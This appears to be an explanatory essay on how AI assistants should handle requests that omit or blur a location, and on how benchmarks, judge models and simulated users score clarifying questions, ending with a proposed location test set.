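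OpenAI counts sending sensitive data to a tool as a side effect, even when the tool only fetches a web page. In one example, a user gives their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit, a US benefit for people on low wages. The assistant finds a website that offers an instant check if the assistant puts both numbers in the web address, and OpenAI marks doing so as a violation. A county is far less sensitive than a Social Security number, but if a benefits tool needs only the county, the assistant has no reason to also send the coordinates or street address.

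### Leaving it to the user

A company can also avoid both questions and tracking by having users name the place. mySidewalk's *Tips for Getting Great Responses from Sidekick*, a help page for an assistant that answers questions about community data, tells users to give a ZIP code or city when they start a new chat. For example, they would ask for the median income in ZIP code 64108, not just "the median income".

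This advice shifts the work from the assistant to the user, but adding a ZIP code to a request takes less effort than answering a question about it afterward. It suits people who use such data at work and soon learn the habit. But it reaches only people who read the help page, and those most likely to leave out the place may never open it.

Someone who wants a figure for a whole city but follows the advice's example closely will also get a precise answer about a smaller area. mySidewalk presents a ZIP code and a city as equally good choices, but 64108 is only one part of Kansas City, Missouri, and its median income may differ from the city's.

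Sidekick should keep the place for follow-up questions, so the user has less to do after the first message. That works for someone studying one city. If they have just compared two, "What about the diabetes rate?" is ambiguous again, and they have to remember to name the city. A box for the place next to the chat would take no more typing than the help page's method. Everyone would see the box, and the user could check at any time which city the next answer will be about.

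## How to measure whether a question was appropriate

In the Fetch test, the same 32 replies scored 100, 78 or 0 percent, depending on the definition of success. Every score for clarifying questions depends on such a definition, because someone has to decide which requests called for a question and which other responses were acceptable.

### Who decides that a request needed a question

Under the strictest rule, an assistant fails if its tool call contains any value that the user did not explicitly state. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running many agent benchmarks under the same conditions, includes this rule in one of its prompts for the language model that judges transcripts. The prompt gives a missing mandatory location as an example of when to ask. It also allows obvious inferences, but a judge that literally followed its last steps, which check each value in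 the call, would fail an assistant for turning "San Francisco" into "San Francisco, CA".

The same team has a more lenient prompt for conversations that lack a required value. The assistant passes if it asks, uses a reasonable default, correctly infers the value from the conversation, or explains what is missing. It fails if it invents a value, silently assumes a critical one, or infers the wrong one.

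Suppose a user mentions living in Fort Edward, New York, and later asks, "Any flood warnings in my county?" The assistant looks up Washington County, New York, and names the county in its reply. The reply passes under the lenient prompt because the assistant inferred the county correctly, but fails under the strict one because the user never said "Washington County". The lenient verdict is the sensible one, since the user had already given the assistant enough information to identify the county.

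Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, grade the assistant from 1 to 5 on workplace requests that withhold one to three details. In one example, a recruiter wants to fill "that senior opening" but doesn't give the job title, the interview time or the hiring manager's ID. An assistant scores 1 if it guesses, 2 if it asks vague or irrelevant questions, 3 if it asks for only some of the missing details, and 4 if it asks for all of them inefficiently. It scores 5 if it asks clearly for all of them and then uses the answers correctly.

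The table applies the three rules to possible replies about "my county".

| What the assistant does | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt | 1–5 rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which county, then uses the answer | Pass | Pass | 5 |
| Works out the county from "I live in Fort Edward, New York" | Fail | Pass | Does not apply, since nothing is missing |
| Assumes a county and says so | Fail | Depends on the judge | 1 |
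| Assumes a county and doesn't say so | Fail | Fail | 1 |

Neither the strict prompt nor the rubric distinguishes a stated assumption from a silent guess, although stating an assumption can be the best response and silently guessing the wrong place can leave a user unaware of a flood. Under the lenient prompt, a judge might count a stated assumption as either a reasonable default or an invented value.

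Somerstep and colleagues tested a model whose most common score was 3, but it often finished the job anyway. They suggest that it could infer enough without asking. Their simulated tools could also explain this. A language model simulates each tool, checks that the values have the right form and then makes up a realistic result. A request for the wrong county would therefore get a plausible answer, and the job would look finished.

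Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, classify missing details by experiment instead of by opinion. They remove a detail from a task and run agents on it several times. The gap is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed but the results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeed. They discard a task if removing the detail turns it into a different but valid request.

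For places, this label would depend on which place the researchers removed. If the model always guesses New York, the gap looks benign when they remove "New York" from a weather request, but every run fails when they remove "Pittsburgh". In both cases the user's words are "What's the weather?", so the assistant should respond the same way.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) avoids lucky guesses by excluding any missing detail that an experienced developer could fill in with a common default, such as three retries. Every missing detail that remains clearly needs a question. But a test built this way would leave out place names like "Boston", for which the assistant should usually go ahead without asking.

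### Precision and recall of asking

Once each request is labeled complete or incomplete, *recall* and *precision* measure how well an assistant chooses when to ask. Recall is the share of incomplete requests on which it asks. Precision is the share of incomplete requests among those on which it asks. F1, the score that Matsnev used, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy is the share of all requests on which the assistant chose correctly between asking and acting.

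Here are four invented assistants, each with 1,000 requests, of which 100 lack a place.

| Assistant | Asks when the place is missing | Asks when it isn't | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80% | 47% | 0.59 | 89% |
| Bold | 50 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 50% | 85% | 0.63 | 94% |
| Always asks | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 10% |
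| Never asks | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 90% |

Accuracy is a poor measure because the assistant that never asks scores higher than the cautious one. The bold assistant has a slightly higher F1 than the cautious one, but that ranking depends on the share of requests that leave out the place. If half of them did and both assistants behaved as before, F1 would be 0.84 for the cautious assistant and 0.66 for the bold one.

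F1 also doesn't account for stakes. The cautious assistant asks 111 more questions and misses 30 fewer gaps. The extra questions are worthwhile if a missed gap is, on average, more than 3.7 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, regardless of which assistant has the higher F1.

It is more informative to report recall, the share of incomplete requests on which the assistant asks, alongside the share of complete requests on which it asks, because neither depends on the proportion of requests that are complete. Recall alone can hide differences between methods. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about similar shares of vague instructions can differ substantially in accuracy once complete instructions are included.

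For longer tasks, researchers count individual questions. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, for an F1 of 14.5 percent. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had 54.3 percent precision, but GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7 percent of the gaps and Opus resolved 61.2 percent. Every task in this benchmark has at least three gaps, so its precision score reflects badly aimed questions but doesn't measure how often a model asks needless questions when a request is complete.

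Asking more questions tends to raise recall and lower precision. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), a study of software requests, found this when it added a final round of questions after the user had finished writing.

More recent models don't always ask about what is missing either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, classified 609 questions. Of these, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and 23 percent were about neither. Some of the 53 percent may still have been appropriate. On tasks that change something, when the user wanted to review the action first, agents asked in 78 percent of cases, mostly to confirm the action. A scorer that accepts only questions about missing details would mark those confirmations as needless.

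Another approach is to measure how much the questions help. When Pu and colleagues gave models a tool for asking questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more of the incomplete tool-use tasks. But GPT-5.2 asked roughly twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so about half of its questions seem to have added nothing.

### Reward and regret

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives each ambiguous question several possible meanings and makes one of them the hidden right answer. The tested model can put up to five questions to a simulated user before it answers. Its reward is

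reward = 1 if it found the right meaning, otherwise 0 − cost of the assistant's text − penalties

The measure deducts an amount proportional to the number of tokens the assistant produces. It also penalizes questions that don't help distinguish between the possible meanings, questions about something already settled, and failure to answer before the limit. Unhelpful replies from the user, such as "I'm not sure", also count against the assistant, though they aren't always its fault.

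*Regret* is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the tested model. The planner is a program that is given the possible meanings and the questions that separate them, but not which meaning is right. Suppose "Washington County" could be any of three equally likely counties, a correct answer earns 1, and each message from the assistant lowers the reward by 0.05. The planner asks "Which state?" and then answers, for a reward of 0.90. An assistant that guesses immediately is right a third of the time, so its average reward is 0.28 and its regret is 0.62. An assistant that asks "The one in Oregon?" and, if the user says no, "The one in New York?" gets 0.87 on average, so its regret is 0.03.

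Asking for clarification can help more with some requests than with others, so Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A score of 0 then means the assistant did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than guessing. In the example, the guesser scores 1 and the assistant that asks the two yes-or-no questions scores 0.05.

The table shows results for four models with a cooperative user.

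| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions per conversation | Cost of text | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and got a lower reward. K2-Think V2 was right in about three quarters of its conversations, yet its reward was far below zero (its published costs and penalties imply −4.32, which differs slightly from the reported reward). Even Gemini had a normalized regret of 0.56, so it achieved less than half of the planner's gain from asking.

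K2-Think's score reflects the length of its text more than how much it bothered the user. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but the penalty for its text was 40 times as large, perhaps because K2-Think is a reasoning model that produces long chains of thought. With a flat penalty of 0.1 per question instead, K2-Think would score around −0.1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.65, which would keep the ranking the same but make the gap much smaller. A flat penalty seems fairer for location queries, because "Which state?" takes the same effort to answer regardless of how much reasoning the model produced before asking.

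The reward also treats every wrong answer alike. If a right answer were worth 10 instead of 1, as it might be for flood warnings, Gemini would score 8.2 and GPT-4.1 7.8, although they are tied in the table. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may need more confirmation.

RegretBench largely omits two kinds of request that are common with places. It excludes many lookups about small places, such as the population of Rejowiec, because nothing in the question suggests that more than one place has that name. It also excludes names with one dominant meaning, such as Neymar. It includes "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because people can expect several forts to share a name.

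These choices make sense for a general test of clarification, but they remove much of what makes places difficult. Users who mean a small town are the most likely to get an answer about somewhere else, and an assistant can find the other candidates in a gazetteer even when the wording gives no hint. Names with one dominant meaning test whether an assistant avoids unnecessary questions, but they would need different scoring because RegretBench makes each meaning equally likely. RegretBench also requires the model to settle on one meaning, so it gives no credit for an answer that covers every candidate.

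### Checking the judges and the simulated users

A scorer has to identify which replies ask a question before it can judge whether the question was appropriate. At Fetch, a keyword check found 25 replies that asked for a location, while a human reader found 29. Keyword checks are especially weak at detecting stated assumptions. For example, "If you meant another state, tell me which" lets the user correct the place but has no question mark. Searching for question marks would also pick up questions that don't concern the place, such as "Would you like tomorrow's forecast too?"

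Language models classify replies more accurately than keyword checks do. On 300 transcripts, Zhu and colleagues' judge agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two people agreed with each other at 0.97. But the transcripts came from a range of benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the judge handles requests that leave out the place. High agreement also shows only that the judge applied its instructions as people did. The strict and lenient prompts could both reach 0.95 and still give opposite verdicts on the Fort Edward conversation.

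Judges are more likely to reject a correct value when it doesn't appear in the conversation they are shown. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on the individual values in tool calls, with each judge set to accept 80 percent of the correct ones. The judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the tool's description listed the defaults. The gap was 56 to 81 points when the source of a correct value had been cut from the judge's input to save space.

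When a place comes from the phone, the account or a much earlier message, a judge that sees only the last few messages could easily mark the right county as invented, and might even prefer a wrong one. In one test, four judges could see a wrong value but not the source of the correct one, and all four usually ranked the wrong value higher. A judge could make the same mistake if the user's account lists New York but the visible messages mention a mother in Pennsylvania. These judges were fairly small models, so a leading model may do better, though the problem persisted from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

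Ma and colleagues largely fixed the problem by having another model read the full history and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the assistant's answer. Hiding the answer matters because when the team showed the judges passages chosen for containing the assistant's value, three of the four accepted about half or more of the wrong values. For a location test, whoever writes the test can include the expected county in each case, and ordinary software can compare that county's code with the code in the tool call, so a judge is needed only for the wording of the reply.

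The software that runs the test can also discourage questions. In Zhu and colleagues' framework, a model submits its final answer by calling a special tool, and the framework can treat a plain-text reply as an incomplete step and prompt the model to continue. A model that wrote "Which state?" might therefore have to try again, which could push it to guess.

Simulated users introduce other errors. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. An assistant can ask an appropriate question and still look up the wrong place if the simulated user invents a county.

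Restricting the simulated user avoids that but makes asking too easy. Pu and colleagues' simulated user sees the original request and answers only questions about the missing details, while Somerstep and colleagues' simulated user has the withheld values in its instructions. Either could always give its county, so "Which county are you in?" would score as well as "Which town are you in?", although many real users could answer only the second. *Asking What Matters* treats whether the user can answer as a separate property of a question, which is the right approach here too.

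RegretBench includes vague and contradictory users as well as cooperative ones, and the type of user changes the results. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same reward, 0.57 and 0.56. With vague users, Qwen's reward fell to 0.43 and Llama's to 0.53, a difference that a test with only cooperative users would not have shown.

### A test set for locations

A test could start from 60 real locations and use five versions of the same request for each. Suppose the tool returns flood warnings by county, and the user means Rochester, New York, which is in Monroe County. The versions differ only in how the user identifies the place, except that the last also differs in an earlier message.

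Each version also has a low-stakes form, in which the user adds, "I'm just curious," and a high-stakes form, in which they add, "I have to decide tonight whether to leave." The tool and the candidate places stay the same, so any change in behavior comes from the stakes. The added sentence shouldn't tell the assistant what to do. In a study by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. But the first prompt also said not to guess and the second said to interrupt only if necessary, so the model may have been following those instructions instead of weighing how disruptive a question would be.

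The test's authors should write down the acceptable responses before they run any model:

| Version | How the user gives the place | Acceptable when curious | Acceptable when deciding whether to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Monroe County, New York" | Answer | Answer |
| Level mismatch | "Rochester, New York" | Find the county and answer | Find the county and answer |
| Ambiguous | "Rochester" | Ask, state an assumption, or report on every Rochester | Ask, or report on every Rochester |
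| Missing | No place | Ask | Ask |
| Solvable from context | "my county", after "I live in Rochester, New York" | Answer | Answer and name the county |

The theory section's formula can settle the less obvious entries. Suppose New York is the right guess for 64 percent of requests about Rochester, and users notice 90 percent of stated errors. If answering for the wrong place is twice as bad as asking a question, a stated assumption has an expected loss of 0.56. If it is 100 times as bad, the expected loss is 4.1. Asking has a loss of 1 in both cases, so it is the better choice only in the second. People may disagree about these numbers, but they can debate them before they know which model benefits.

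A few extra cases should cover what this example leaves out. In Portland, Oregon, a lookup returns three counties, so the assistant has to ask or report on all three. A request about "Boston" tests whether the assistant can assume the best-known place of that name without asking. In another case, the user asks about "my county", but the only place mentioned in the conversation is where the user's mother lives. The test should also separate requests that omit the place from those that refer to it ambiguously, because Pu and colleagues found that a vague reference such as "the file" can lead agents to make a confident wrong assumption when removing the reference might have prompted a question.

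For the ambiguous version, each place should be the hidden one in proportion to how often users mean it, or to its population if the operator has no records. In 100 runs with "Rochester", about 64 users would mean New York and 36 Minnesota. An assistant that silently picks New York would be right about 64 times, but the test should still record all 100 runs as silent guesses.

A script can play the user. It should always include the user's town and state, but in perhaps a quarter of cases it should omit the county and answer "Which county?" with "I don't know, I live in Rochester." The assistant can then recover by asking for the state or looking up the town. A fixed script won't invent details, but someone still has to check that it recognizes differently worded questions.

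Measuring this takes at least two scores. The *needless-question rate* is the share of complete, mismatched and context-solvable requests on which the assistant asks for the place. The Portland cases and the one about the user's mother don't count toward it, because a question is reasonable there. The *wrong-place rate* is the share of all requests for which the final answer is about somewhere the user didn't mean. It should be reported separately for replies that named the place and replies that didn't, because the user has a fair chance of noticing the mistake only if the place is named.

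With 60 locations and two levels of stakes, each version has 120 requests, so a measured rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that usually asks from one that usually guesses, but not to rank models with similar rates. Running each request three times would show how often the same model changes its response. The test has equal shares of the five versions, but an operator can weight them by how often each occurs in its own product.
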